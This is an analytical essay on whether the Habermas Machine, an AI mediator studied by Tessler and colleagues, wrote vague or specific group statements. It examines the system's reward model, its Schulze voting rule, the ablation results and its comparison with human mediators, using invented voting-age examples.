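# How specific were the Habermas Machine's group statements?

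## What did the experiments produce, and what would make a group statement vague?

The Habermas Machine (HM) is an AI system that reads several people's opinions on a political question and writes a short statement they might all endorse. Researchers at Google DeepMind built it and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, October 2024) reported research with 5,734 adults living in the UK.

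In a citizens' assembly, a small, randomly chosen but representative group of ordinary people debates a matter of policy. France, Canada and Iceland have used such assemblies for national decisions. They are expensive and slow, they only work with limited numbers of people, and some people get more of a hearing than others. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could do part of the work of a "caucus mediator", who meets each party in private and then proposes something everyone can accept.

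The result that drew the most attention was that group members chose the HM's statements over those by human mediators 56% of the time. But one easy way to write a statement that everyone will accept is to say very little in it. Checking whether the HM's statements won support that way means examining the texts themselves, and this takes some care because "vague" covers several different faults.

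### One round of deliberation

Groups usually had five members. A session lasted about an hour and covered three questions in turn, drawn from a pool of roughly 5,500 on British public policy. One example in the article is "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" Members rated their position on each question before the main session and again at the end.

For each question, members first had five minutes to write their opinion alone. Opinions had to be between 10 and 200 words long, and they averaged 65. Most people gave a position and a reason for it. The HM then turned the opinions into several candidate group statements, which the researchers call initial statements. Each member rated how strongly they endorsed each candidate and the quality of its argument (whatever they thought of its conclusion), and ranked the candidates by how much they agreed with them. A ranked-choice count of these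 rankings determined the winner.

Each member then saw the winning initial statement and wrote a short critique, again in private, saying what was wrong or right with it. The HM used these critiques, the original opinions and the winning initial statement to produce a set of revised statements, which the members also rated and ranked. Finally, each member chose between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one, and filled in a brief survey on whether the round had changed their mind. The round took about 15 minutes, and the participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements.

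Two features of this procedure could make a group statement vague. First, the HM had to condense the members' opinions. Five opinions of average length total about 325 words, while the HM's statements averaged 126 words in the one experiment for which the article gives a figure. Nothing in the procedure determined whether the HM cut repetition or detail. Second, the members never talked to one another. In a conversation, someone can ask what another person means by "mature". Here, members learned what the others thought only through the group statement, and the critique was their only chance to object that it was unclear.

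### How the HM writes a statement

The HM consists of a voting rule and two language models, both adapted from DeepMind's Chinchilla model. The larger model, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), drafts 16 candidate statements from the members' texts. The smaller one, called the reward model, has 1.4 billion parameters and predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on that member's opinion and any critique they wrote. The researchers trained both models on the ratings and rankings of earlier participants. The HM combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting in which near-identical drafts do not split the vote, and outputs the winner. To offer a group several statements, it repeats this process several times, so each statement the group sees has already won a simulated vote of its members.

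### The seven evaluation experiments

Tessler and colleagues ran seven experiments to evaluate the finished system. The first three involved a total of 1,692 people in 349 groups, and the article mostly reports them together. The role given below for each of the three comes from the title of its preregistration, the plan that the researchers filed in advance.

1. Main experiment 1 tested the contribution of fine-tuning, meaning the extra training on participants' data, and of the second round of statements.
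2. Main experiment 2 compared further versions of the system, to find out which components mattered.
3. Main experiment 3 tested whether the results carried over to topics that the researchers had kept out of the training data.
4. The critique exclusion experiment (245 people, 50 groups) compared statements from an HM that had the members' critiques with statements from an HM that did not.
5. The opinion exposure experiment (372 people, 75 groups) had members read and rate each other's opinions, with no mediation at all.
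6. The human mediator experiment (439 people, 75 groups) set the HM's statement beside one by a participant whom the researchers had randomly assigned to act as mediator. There was no critique phase.
7. The virtual citizens' assembly repeated the main procedure with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met for three weekly sessions in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions.

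Six of the seven experiments produced group statements that readers can examine for content. The opinion exposure experiment produced none, because its participants rated only each other's paragraphs.

### What "common ground" asks of a statement

The researchers' stated aim was to help people find common ground, by which they mean something weaker than agreement on what to do. On their account, a group has found common ground when its members agree on a pool of shared information that can inform later proposals. The idea comes from *Finding common ground* (Morrissey and Boswell, 2020). Morrissey and Boswell took it from the philosophy of language and proposed it as a standard for democratic deliberation when theorists of deliberation had given up on full consensus.

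*Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) defines a proposition as common ground in a group if every member accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, believes that every member accepts it, believes that every member believes this, and so on without end.

For Stalnaker, to accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason, which need not be that one believes it. Suppose Alice remarks at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier, but he lets the mistake pass because the drink doesn't matter to the conversation. For the rest of the conversation, it is common ground that the man is drinking a martini, although Bob doesn't believe it. In the same way, someone who wants to keep the voting age at 18 could accept "16-year-olds have a stake in what Parliament decides" as a premise for the next stage of a debate. Tessler and colleagues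 allow for something similar when they suggest that people may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process, a "settled disagreement", without believing every part of it.

This aim leaves the door open to empty statements, and the reason is almost mechanical. In Stalnaker's model a proposition corresponds to the set of possible situations in which it is true, and acceptance follows the same logic as belief, so a person who accepts a statement also accepts whatever follows from it. Let S be a statement and T a weaker one that S entails. Then

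$$\{\text{members who accept } S\} \subseteq \{\text{members who accept } T\}.$$

In this model, weakening a statement can never lose signatures and may well gain some. A statement weakened far enough becomes "either we should lower the voting age or we should not". Everyone accepts this, everyone knows that everyone accepts it, and so on, so it fully meets the definition.

Real readers are harder to please than those in the model. Someone may rate a true platitude low because it omits the one point they cared about or because it wastes their time. The inequality only describes what the aim permits, so it isn't evidence about what the HM wrote.

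The aim also partly answers the problem. The shared information is supposed to be useful to later proposals, and a statement that is true whatever one decides is not. For Stalnaker, the point of saying something is to distinguish among possibilities that are still open. People can accept an empty statement even though it doesn't do this. The endorsement question in the experiments ("do you personally agree with this statement?") tests for acceptance but not usefulness. It is a rather strict test, since it asks for personal agreement, while common ground requires only acceptance.

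Members of a group may also understand the same statement differently. If two people both sign "mature 16-year-olds should have the vote", one with nearly all 16-year-olds in mind and the other with a handful of prodigies, they have not accepted the same thing. Stalnaker calls a conversation's context defective when the participants presuppose different things, and he points out that they may not notice. A rating scale would not reveal the difference either, because it would record that both people strongly agree. Such a statement may therefore only look like common ground, whereas a weak statement can be something the members really do agree on, even if it says little.

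In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), the HM's designers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues, distinguish first-person statements of shared values ("We believe ABC") from clarifications of a dispute ("The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y"). They count both as common ground and place the 2024 study's statements in the first class. They also warn that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups might yield "short, bland statements", though they note that the 2024 study found informative statements in small groups.

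### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Four short statements on the voting age will help separate the different faults that people call vagueness. They are invented examples, which neither the HM nor any participant wrote. For simplicity, suppose that only four policies are possible: a voting age of 18 in every election, 16 in council elections but 18 in all others, 16 in every election, and 21 in every election.

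| Invented statement | Policies it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Parliament should settle the voting age after hearing from young people." | None | The age |
| "Sixteen-year-olds who are mature enough should have the vote." | Either none, or 18 and 21 in every election, depending on who counts as mature | Who is mature, and which elections are meant |
| "The voting age should be 16 in every election held in the UK." | The other three | When the change should come |
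| "We agree on 16 for council elections. For general elections, three of us want 18 and two want 16." | 18 in every election and 21 in every election | The age for general elections |

A statement's specificity is how much it rules out. One statement is more specific than another if it excludes every policy the other excludes and at least one more. By this definition, the demand for 16 in every election is the most specific of the four statements, and the sentence about Parliament is the least. But the ranking depends on which policies are being considered. If the question had been who should decide the voting age, the sentence about Parliament would have ruled out the courts and a referendum, and the demand for 16 would have ruled out nothing. When two statements each exclude a policy that the other permits, the definition doesn't rank them, and somebody has to decide how much each exclusion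 counts.

A statement S is vague when the edge of R(S) is unclear, whatever the size of R(S). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports that philosophers widely agree that a term is vague because it has borderline cases, where it is unclear whether the term applies. "Mature enough" has many such cases. A supporter of votes at 16 can sign the second statement believing that most 16-year-olds qualify, and an opponent can sign it believing that none do, without either misusing the words, so there is no clear boundary to what the statement commits them to.

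A statement can have either property without the other. The sentence about Parliament clearly takes no position on age, so it excludes nothing on the list. If the third statement said "about 16", it would be vague (does 17 count?) but would still exclude 21. Philosophers call leaving options open, as the Parliament sentence does, generality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ambiguity gives the example of "uncle", which leaves open whether the man is a mother's brother or a father's but does not blur the difference between them.

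An ambiguous phrase has more than one meaning, and each meaning may be precise. Suppose the third statement had asked for a voting age of 16 "in UK elections". That could mean elections to the UK Parliament, or any election in the UK, including those for town councils. Each meaning excludes a different set of policies, and the reader does not know which set the writer intended. One question to the writer would settle it, whereas asking the writer of "mature enough" what it meant would probably produce another vague phrase.

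Hedging weakens the writer's commitment to a claim, with words such as "may", "perhaps" or "could be worth considering". If "perhaps" were added to the third statement, a defender of 18 could sign it without contradiction, so the statement would be less specific. But some softening only adds politeness. "On balance, and with respect for those who see it differently, we would set the voting age at 16 in every election" excludes exactly as much as the blunt version did. Measuring vagueness by counting cautious words would get this case wrong.

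Length, the number of words, is the easiest of the five to measure and probably the least informative. Three more sentences at the start of the third statement, about how some people value fresh voices and others worry about experience, would double its length without excluding any more policies. Adding "from the next general election" at the end would rule out every later starting date with only five words. A mediator who wants to show each member that their view was heard still has good reason to write the three sentences. They may also be fair, and may be what people like about the text.

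The fourth statement shows that a group can disagree and still produce a specific statement. It openly reports that the group has not agreed on general elections, but it excludes two of the four policies. It is also very exact about opinion within the group. If each of the five members wants a voting age of either 16 or 18 for general elections, there are six possible splits, from five against nobody to nobody against five, and the statement rules out five of them.

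It also shows a way around the inequality of the last section. Weakening a claim about policy gains signatures but loses content. A report of who wants what can gain signatures without losing content, because the three who want 18 and the two who want 16 can all endorse it as accurate. A group statement can therefore be both widely endorsed and highly specific, at least when a mediator is free to write in this form. Tessler and colleagues allow for this, noting that a group statement "need not express a singular view". However, such a report cannot give a single answer on general elections to an organiser who needs one.

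None of this shows which kind of text the HM tended to write. The researchers recorded endorsement, rankings and ratings of argument quality from group members, and ratings of clarity, informativeness and other qualities from outside readers. They also measured the length of each text and computed an estimate of where it stood between yes and no. Which of the five properties did those measures capture?

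## Did the system's training reward vague statements?

The HM's training drew on two of these measures, the quality ratings and the rankings. Neither measured how much a statement ruled out. If training made the HM's statements more or less vague, it did so indirectly, because participants tended to rate or rank such statements higher.

### What the two models learned from

Tessler and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model, which writes the drafts, on examples from earlier rounds of data collection. Each example paired what a group's members had written with a group statement that participants had rated highly for quality. The examples covered 578 groups and 1,630 questions. Such training makes a model more likely to write text like its examples.

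The HM's predecessor was trained in much the same way at this stage. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) explain in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* that they chose the examples by quality and deliberately ignored how far people agreed with them. They wanted drafts with a variety of stances, so that a later step could pick the one that suited the group.

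In the HM, that later step depends on the smaller reward model. It reads a question, one member's opinion (and critique, if there is one) and one candidate statement, and outputs a single number, the reward. To train it, the researchers broke participants' rankings into pairs, so that a ranking of four statements, for example, gives six pairs. They then fitted the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the rewards of two statements A and B into the probability that member *i* prefers A:

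$$P_i(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{e^{r_i(A)}}{e^{r_i(A)}+e^{r_i(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i(A)-r_i(B))}}$$

Here $r_i(A)$ is the reward the model assigns to A based on what member *i* wrote. If the two statements have equal rewards, the probability that the member prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the preferences that participants expressed as probable as possible.

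The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 103 and 102 give the same probability as rewards of 3 and 2, so the formula doesn't measure how much people approve of a statement in absolute terms. If every participant found a platitude acceptable but ranked it last, the model would learn to give it a low reward.

The researchers also trained the reward model to predict whether a statement's quality rating was high or low, and penalised wrong predictions through an "auxiliary loss". The HM's election uses only the predicted rankings, so this second task probably affects the outcome indirectly, by shaping which features of a statement the model responds to.

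The election uses the Schulze method, which compares the 16 drafts two at a time and counts how many members prefer each. A draft that beats every other draft (a Condorcet winner) wins. Sometimes there is no such draft, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, where each chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. It picks a draft whose strongest chain to every rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. Under this method, a group of ten near-identical bland drafts is no more likely to produce the winner than a single bland draft.

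The election can only pick a specific statement if the larger model has written one. Tessler and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that they added no special mechanism to make the drafts diverse, apart from preventing exact repeats.

### Why approval favours the weaker statement

The suspicion that the HM drifted towards vagueness rests on entailment: a weaker statement never has fewer supporters than a stronger one that entails it. Take these two invented statements:

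- A: "Sixteen-year-olds should have the vote in every election."
- B: "Sixteen-year-olds should have some say in politics."

The statement that 16-year-olds should have a vote entails the statement that they should have a say, because voting is one way of having a say. The vaguer statement may also attract people who would rather give 16-year-olds a youth council. A system that picks the statement with the most supporters can therefore pick the more specific one only if the two are tied.

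Measuring degrees of agreement doesn't necessarily help. B is true whenever A is, so a consistent person can't think A is more likely than B. If participants used "agree" to mean "am confident that this is true", they would always rate and rank B at least as high as A.

But when people are asked how far they agree with a political statement, they often seem to rate how well it expresses what they think. Someone who has campaigned for votes at 16 may find B true but weak. That person would rank A first, and the entailment argument doesn't show how people rank statements they accept.

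### A five-person election

Suppose three members of a group want votes at 16 and two want to keep the age at 18. On the seven-point scale, where 5 means "somewhat agree", the three supporters give A a 7 and B a 5. The two opponents give A a 2 and B a 6, since they are happy with youth councils. Everyone at least somewhat agrees with B, the vague statement, but whether it wins depends on the rule for combining the ratings.

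| Rule for choosing | A (votes at 16) | B (some say) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of members who accept it | 3 | 5 | B |
| Highest average rating | 5.0 | 5.4 | B |
| Highest rating from the least satisfied member | 2 | 5 | B |
| Head-to-head vote, as in the Schulze method | 3 | 2 | A |

If the reward model predicted the rankings correctly, the HM would choose A. Choosing by ranking is therefore not the same as maximising approval, although Tessler and colleagues describe the HM as trained to maximise endorsement.

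The predecessor would have chosen B. Bakker and colleagues also generated 16 drafts, but they trained their reward model on differences between agreement ratings and picked the draft with the highest average predicted agreement. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues explained that they preferred rankings because averaging assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be weighed against another's, and because it may let people gain influence by exaggerating. These reasons don't concern vagueness, but the change also removed an advantage that weak statements had under averaging.

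Statement A wins here even though two of the five members reject it. The ranking rule keeps the statement's content by following the majority, which is odd for a system meant to find common ground.

It also doesn't keep the specific content in every group. Suppose that two members want a voting age of 16 in every election, two want 18, and the fifth wants 16 for council elections only. Each position has its own specific draft, and everyone ranks their own position first and "some say in politics" second. The vague draft wins even though it is nobody's first choice, because it beats the drafts for 16 and 18 by three votes to two each and the council compromise by four to one.

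So a specific statement is safe when a majority prefers it to the vague alternative, and in trouble when members want different specific things. (Larger groups would presumably want more different things, which fits the designers' worry about bland statements there.)

The groups in the experiments probably agreed on some points and split on others. Most questions could be answered yes or no, and when five people each take a side, at least three are on the same one. In 23% of rounds in the three main experiments, there was no initial disagreement, so a statement could take the group's side without losing anyone's support. But people who share a "yes" can still differ over dates, exceptions and costs. Given the voting rule, the election should favour statements that take a side but stay vague about the details that divide the people on it, though the actual texts might not match this prediction.

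The reward model adds further uncertainty because it has to predict participants' rankings from short written opinions. A 65-word opinion on the voting age may not mention council elections, in which case it gives little indication of whether the participant would like a draft that singles them out. The prediction then depends on how earlier participants ranked statements containing details they hadn't raised. The HM would have learned to leave such details out if those participants disliked them, or to include them if they found them helpful.

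### What the predecessor wrote

Some published examples show which drafts the 2022 system chose in practice. It picked drafts by average agreement, the rule under which the vague statement won above.

The appendix to *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) gives one group's opinions on whether to ban smoking in the home. Three of the four members opposed a ban and one supported it. The full system's statement was against a ban in the home but for one in public places. Two members strongly agreed with this statement, one somewhat agreed, and the supporter of a home ban somewhat disagreed. Without the selection step, the same fine-tuned model generated a statement in favour of a ban only where children are present. One member agreed with that statement, two were neutral and one disagreed.

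The two statements averaged 5.5 and 4.0 on the seven-point scale. The higher-rated one took an unqualified position on the question and lost one member's support as a result. Two people gave this blunt rule the highest rating, which suggests that people used "agree" to mean something closer to "this is my view" than to "this is unlikely to be false".

A second example is the full system's statement on subsidising house prices, a question the researchers picked at random from those that divided the group discussing them. The statement opened with the claim that the government should subsidise house prices. The rest was one member's opinion, copied word for word, including the conditions that recipients should be in work and not claiming benefits. The statement isn't vague, though it is flawed as a consensus because another member of the group had opposed any subsidy.

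These two examples show that choosing drafts for predicted agreement doesn't always produce platitudes, even with an averaging rule, but they are too few to show what the system usually did.

### Whether quality ratings discouraged vagueness

The quality ratings could have discouraged vague statements, because they covered a statement's argument rather than its conclusion. A reader who agrees with a statement that young people should have "some say" may still notice that it contains no argument. If enough readers gave such statements low ratings, the larger model's training examples would have excluded them, and the reward model would have learned to predict low ratings for them.

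How much this helped depends on the cut-off and on what people meant by quality. For the predecessor, the main text of the 2022 paper gives the cut-off as an average rating of 6 out of 7, but the appendix says that statements used for training needed an average above 5, or "somewhat good quality". The researchers tried several cut-offs between 4 and 6 and found that 5 worked best. A fluent, balanced paragraph with little content might well have been rated above 5.

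Bakker and colleagues also raise the possibility that people used quality as a proxy for agreement, in which case the quality ratings would mostly repeat the agreement ratings. Their data suggest that the two were at least partly separate, because leaving a member's opinion out of the model's input lowered that member's agreement without clearly lowering their quality rating (the numbers are below).

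Even so, quality is not a measure of specificity. A statement can be clear, fair and well argued without supporting or ruling out any policy, and a very specific demand can be badly argued.

### Which component raised endorsement

Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper sums up the 2024 ablations, experiments that each removed one component of the system to see how much worse it did. They write that the simulated election (the reward model and voting rule together) did the most to produce statements that groups endorsed highly.

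The election selects for agreement, so it is the step suspected of favoring vague statements. It also raised endorsement more than any other component. If the larger model had produced most of the gain by itself, the entailment argument would have applied to less of it.

The predecessor's ablations are more detailed. Bakker and colleagues compared four versions, all using a Chinchilla model with 70 billion parameters. Two relied on a prompt without fine-tuning, one with three worked examples and one with none. The third was fine-tuned but produced only one draft, and the fourth, the full system, chose the best of 16 drafts by predicted agreement. The figures below, from the appendix, cover only questions on which the group's members started on different sides. The first column of results counts rounds in which a version produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with.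 The second counts statements that divided the group less than a plain "We should..." version of the question did. Square brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Rounds with unanimous support | Statements less divisive than the original question |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 33.8% [28.7, 39.2] | 54.6% [50.8, 58.4] |
| Prompt with three examples | 31.6% [26.4, 36.6] | 53.1% [49.4, 57.2] |
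| Fine-tuned, one draft | 31.9% [26.8, 36.9] | 58.8% [54.9, 62.6] |
| Fine-tuned, best of 16 | 40.8% [35.4, 46.2] | 65.6% [61.9, 69.3] |

Fine-tuning on highly rated statements did nothing visible for unanimity. Selecting by predicted agreement raised it by about nine percentage points.

For individual agreement ratings, however, fine-tuning had the larger effect. It raised the odds of a higher rating by about 49% compared with prompting with examples, and selection raised them by about another 13% (converted from the reported regression coefficients, 0.40 and 0.12). On topics kept out of training, the two effects were closer, at roughly 42% and 30%. So in the predecessor, learning from good statements increased general agreement more than selection did, although selection was better at persuading the last dissenter.

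Unanimity could have risen because selection favoured vaguer drafts, which are good at winning over the last dissenter, or because it favoured better compromises. Participants' quality ratings hint at the second explanation, since they rose with the selection step as well as with fine-tuning. If selection had worked mainly by choosing vaguer text, and participants rated vague text lower, the ratings should have fallen. I would not put much weight on this argument, though, because it assumes that participants did rate vague text lower.

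The choice of voting rule may also have mattered less in practice than it does in the five-person example. Bakker and colleagues tried three rules for picking among the drafts: the highest average predicted agreement, the highest predicted agreement from the least satisfied member, and the highest product of all the members' scores. The entailment argument implies that the second rule should favour weak statements most, but participants' ratings did not differ reliably between the three. The researchers think this is partly because drafts chosen for their average also did well with the least satisfied member. Another possible reason is that 16 drafts from one model were too alike for the rule to matter. The comparison was based on participants' ratings, however, and two statements with equal ratings can differ a good deal in what they rule out.

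### Did the statements depend on the members' opinions?

A system could win agreement with text that has little to do with the people in the group. For example, it might learn that British adults like sentences about fairness and balance, and write those regardless of what anyone had said. Bakker and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine's predecessor for this failure.

The researchers' main evaluation used groups of five. The model received all five opinions for some statements, and for others the researchers left out one or two without saying so. All five members then rated each statement for agreement and quality. For each statement based on three or four opinions, the researchers subtracted the median agreement of the members left out from the median agreement of the members included. Both sets of members rated the same statement, so an easy topic or an elegant sentence should have raised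 both medians about equally.

If the statements were wholly generic, members whose opinions the model never received should have agreed with them about as much as the other members did. For the full system, they agreed less, by an average of 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). They rated the statements' quality only 0.10 points lower, and the true difference could easily be zero (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.25). The difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.0036).

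The difference in agreement is good evidence that the statements were not wholly generic. A platitude that everyone accepts equally would not have produced it, and neither would a statement that people liked only for its style.

However, the test doesn't measure specificity, as two imaginary systems show. The first repeats the concerns that members mention without taking a position: "We recognise both the energy of young people and the value of experience." This rules out no voting age, but members whose concerns appear in it may well rate it higher than members whose concerns don't. The second system ignores the opinions and always writes "The voting age should be 16 in every election from next year." That statement rules out a great deal, but the test would show no effect because leaving out someone's opinion wouldn't change the text.

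The size of the effect is hard to interpret for a similar reason. If the member left out shares the others' view, even a very precise statement of that view will please everyone equally. In about half of the rounds in this evaluation, all the members started on the same side of the question, which limited how large a difference could appear. The average of 0.47 might come from a modest effect in all groups or a large one in the groups that disagreed.

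The result also comes from the predecessor, which used an averaging rule and a larger reward model. The HM kept the basic design, so its statements very likely depended on the opinions too. That doesn't show how much the statements committed anyone to. The comparison with human mediators comes closer to measuring this, because outside readers judged how informative the statements were.

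## Were the AI's statements more specific than the human mediators'?

In the human mediator experiment, every group saw an AI statement and a human one on the same question. None of the measures counted what either statement ruled out, so any conclusion about specificity has to come from people's reactions to them. The most useful reactions are outside readers' judgements of how clear and informative the statements were.

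### How the comparison worked

Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six. The total was 439 people rather than 450, so some groups must have been short of a member. The researchers chose one person in each group at random to be the mediator, which left about 364 people to write opinions and judge the results. The experiment had four rounds, one more than the main experiments, so it produced at most 300 pairs of statements.

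In each round, the group received one statement from the HM and one from its human mediator, ranked them, and rated both for endorsement and quality. The round ended there, without critiques.

The mediators were amateurs with some training in how to write an effective group statement. They earned a bonus each time the group liked their statement best, and the bonuses could raise their basic pay by about half. The researchers also worked on ways to encourage the mediators to write at some length over several pilot tests, and ran further tests to check that they complied.

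A mediator needed several minutes to write a statement. The HM took seconds, including the time to run its simulated election among 16 drafts. The mediators had no comparable way to test their drafts. The experiment compared the HM with ordinary people who had some instruction and good reason to try. Professional mediators, whom it didn't test, might be better at finding words that commit a group to something.

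### How large was the HM's lead?

Members preferred the HM's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. Using a regression model that accounts for repeated choices by the same people, the researchers estimated the chance of preferring the HM's statement at 57.5% (confidence interval 53.5 to 61.4). The lead is therefore unlikely to be due to luck, but it is modest. The phrase "consistently preferred" in the article's summary is right if it means that the average is reliably above half, not that the HM won nearly every time. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues describe human mediators as competitive with the AI in groups of up to five.

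The 56% is the share of all choices that favored the HM's statement, and each participant could make several choices. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) instead describes it as more than 56% of participants preferring AI statements. If everybody had picked the HM's statement in two rounds and the mediator's in the other two, the HM would have won 50% of the choices even though nobody preferred it overall.

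The ratings also favoured the HM, with an odds ratio of 1.36 for endorsement and 1.54 for quality. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1, and an 80% chance means odds of 4. Now draw a line anywhere on the seven-point scale, for example between "somewhat agree" and "agree". An odds ratio of 1.36 means that the odds of a rating above the line were 36% higher for the HM's statement than for the mediator's. This is not the same as 36% more people agreeing. The difference in people depends on how many rated the mediator's statement above the line to begin with, as some made-up starting points show:

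| Ratings above the line for the mediators' statements | For the HM's, with an odds ratio of 1.36 (endorsement) | For the HM's, with an odds ratio of 1.54 (quality) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 28% |
| 50% | 58% | 61% |
| 80% | 84% | 86% |

So the HM's statements gained somewhere between four and eleven percentage points in these examples.

The HM's statements had a larger lead over the human mediators' for quality of argument than for endorsement, though the difference could be due to chance. Statements that won by giving nobody anything to object to should show the opposite pattern. This is only weak evidence that the HM's statements didn't win that way, because people may rate the argument highly in any statement they agree with.

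In an exploratory analysis of the rounds that human mediators won, the researchers found that members' views converged about as much as they did with the HM. They suggest that the procedure itself, rather than anything special about the AI, may produce the convergence. If so, the convergence isn't evidence that the HM's statements were more specific.

### What the outside readers judged

The researchers also recruited 155 third-party raters to judge the statements on nine qualities, with five raters per statement. The table below gives the results reported in the article's text. A positive difference means a higher rating for the HM. The odds ratios are converted from the reported coefficients, on the assumption that the researchers used the same kind of model here as for endorsement.

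| Quality of the statement | Difference, HM against human (standard error) | P value | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and informative | +0.449 (0.14) | 0.001 | 1.57 |
| Illogical | −0.26 (0.11) | 0.022 | 0.77 |
| Captures the majority's perspective | +0.225 (0.11) | 0.037 | 1.25 |
| Represents the writer's own opinion | −0.226 (0.10) | 0.028 | 0.80 |
| Gives a fair summary of the opinions | None detected | | |
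| Includes the minority view | None detected | | |
| Polarising | None detected | | |

The rating for clear and informative is the strongest result. If the two kinds of statement were alike and the nine judgements were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one P value below 0.05. A common and rather strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. That gives 0.0056 here, and only the P value for clear and informative is below it. The article's text mentions no such correction. Four false positives out of nine would be very unlikely if the judgements were independent, so the other three differences may well be real too. But the judgements are probably not independent, because a reader who likes a text tends to rate it higher on everything.

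Finding no difference on the last three qualities is weak evidence that the statements were equal on them. The standard errors were between 0.10 and 0.14 on the qualities with reported figures. If the standard error was similar for the fair-summary question, a true difference of about 0.22, as large as the one for the majority's perspective, would have been missed roughly half the time.

### What "clear and informative" could mean

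The article's text gives a single coefficient for "clearer and more informative", which suggests that raters answered one question about both. (The text names seven of the nine qualities if so, and eight if the two were separate, so the count doesn't settle it.) A combined question makes specificity hard to judge, because a rater who found a statement perfectly clear but almost empty could give it only one rating. For example, "Parliament should settle the voting age after hearing from young people" is clear but doesn't say what the voting age should be. A large language model probably writes smoother sentences than a member of the public working for a bonus, which might account for much of the AI's lead. The lower rating for "illogical" fits this explanation.

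*Agora* (2026), which presents a tool for teaching people to find consensus, scores clarity and specificity separately. Under its scoring instructions, a statement gets one mark out of 100 for clarity and another for how concrete and testable its positions are. An ambiguous statement such as "the wage should be fair" may have high support and still deserve a low score for quality. Scored this way, the HM's statements could have been clearer than the mediators' but less specific, or both clearer and more specific.

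But if raters did attend to how informative the statements were, their understanding of "informative" would depend partly on what they had read. They presumably saw the participants' opinions, since they could hardly judge whether a statement summarised those opinions fairly without knowing them, and the article describes their task as assessing "transcript quality". A rater who has just read five people's views on the voting age might call a statement informative because it reports those views in detail, because it contains facts and reasons, or because it makes plain what should happen, and only the last of these is specificity about policy.

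A new invented passage, set beside the blunt demand from the earlier examples, shows how far apart these can be:

- "Sixteen-year-olds can work and pay tax, but most of them still live with their parents. Some of us stress their stake in public decisions, and others their lack of experience."
- "The voting age should be 16 in every election held in the UK."

Many readers would find the longer passage more informative because it gives facts, reasons and an account of the disagreement, yet it is compatible with every voting age. The blunt demand is far more specific, but it doesn't explain why anyone would support it.

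Raters would probably still have given a complete platitude a low score. After reading five opinions on what the voting age should be, few would call the sentence about Parliament informative. The rating is therefore some evidence that the HM's statements had more content than the mediators' did, though it doesn't show what kind of content.

The result for the majority's perspective is more helpful in one way, because it concerns the position a statement takes. A statement that avoids the question can't capture what most of the group thinks about it, so if the HM captured the majority's view better than the mediators did, its statements probably took sides at least as clearly as theirs. This fits half of the prediction from the HM's voting rule, that its statements would take a side. The other half was that they would stay vague about details such as dates and costs, and none of the judgements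 named in the text covers those.

Raters also thought that the HM's statements were less likely to represent the writer's own opinion. That could mean that the HM was better at combining several people's views, while some mediators included their own. It could also mean that the HM's statements had less substance, because a statement with little substance seldom sounds like anyone's personal opinion. Blander statements should also seem less polarising, but the polarisation ratings showed no detectable difference. This counts slightly against the idea that the HM's statements were preferred because they were bland.

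### "Unbiased" statements and "perceived fairness"

Tessler and colleagues describe these results rather differently in the article's abstract, where they write that "Participants (N = 5734)" preferred the AI's statements to the human mediators', "rating them as more informative, clear, and unbiased". But 5,734 is the number of people in the whole project. Only the 439 people in the human mediator experiment were in groups that compared AI statements with human ones, and about 75 of them were the mediators. The ratings for clarity and informativeness came from the 155 third-party raters, not from the groups.

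The word "unbiased" is harder to trace. The closest match among the qualities the text names is that the HM's statements seemed less like the writer's own opinion. Including the writer's opinion is one kind of bias, but a statement without it can still give a lopsided account of everyone else's. Whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly is a more direct question, and the raters' answers to it showed no detectable difference between the HM and the human mediators.

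The article's one-page summary correctly credits the ratings to "external judges", but it lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which the HM scored higher. This seems inconsistent with the result for fair summaries. The phrase might refer to a quality that the main text doesn't name, or to the result about the writer's opinion. In 2026 the team wrote that the HM's statements were "perceived as more impartial" than those of people acting as mediators, which is closer to what the raters judged.

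Other writers have repeated the broader version. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a paper on using AI to scale up deliberation, lists fairness among the qualities on which the AI's statements scored higher. It also describes all 5,734 participants as a representative sample, though only the 200 in the virtual citizens' assembly were recruited to match the population.

The raters detected no advantage for the HM in including the minority's view, so the published ratings don't support the idea that its statements set out each side's position in detail. Readers told that the statements were more informative and less biased may still assume this, because a claim about bias is easily mistaken for one about content.

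### Twenty-one extra words

The HM's statements averaged 125.9 words (confidence interval 121.4 to 130.1) and the mediators' averaged 105 (100.2 to 108.5). The HM's were about 20% longer, even after the researchers tried to get longer statements from the mediators.

The earlier voting-age examples showed that extra words can add either courtesies or commitments. The averages don't indicate which the HM's extra 21 words contained.

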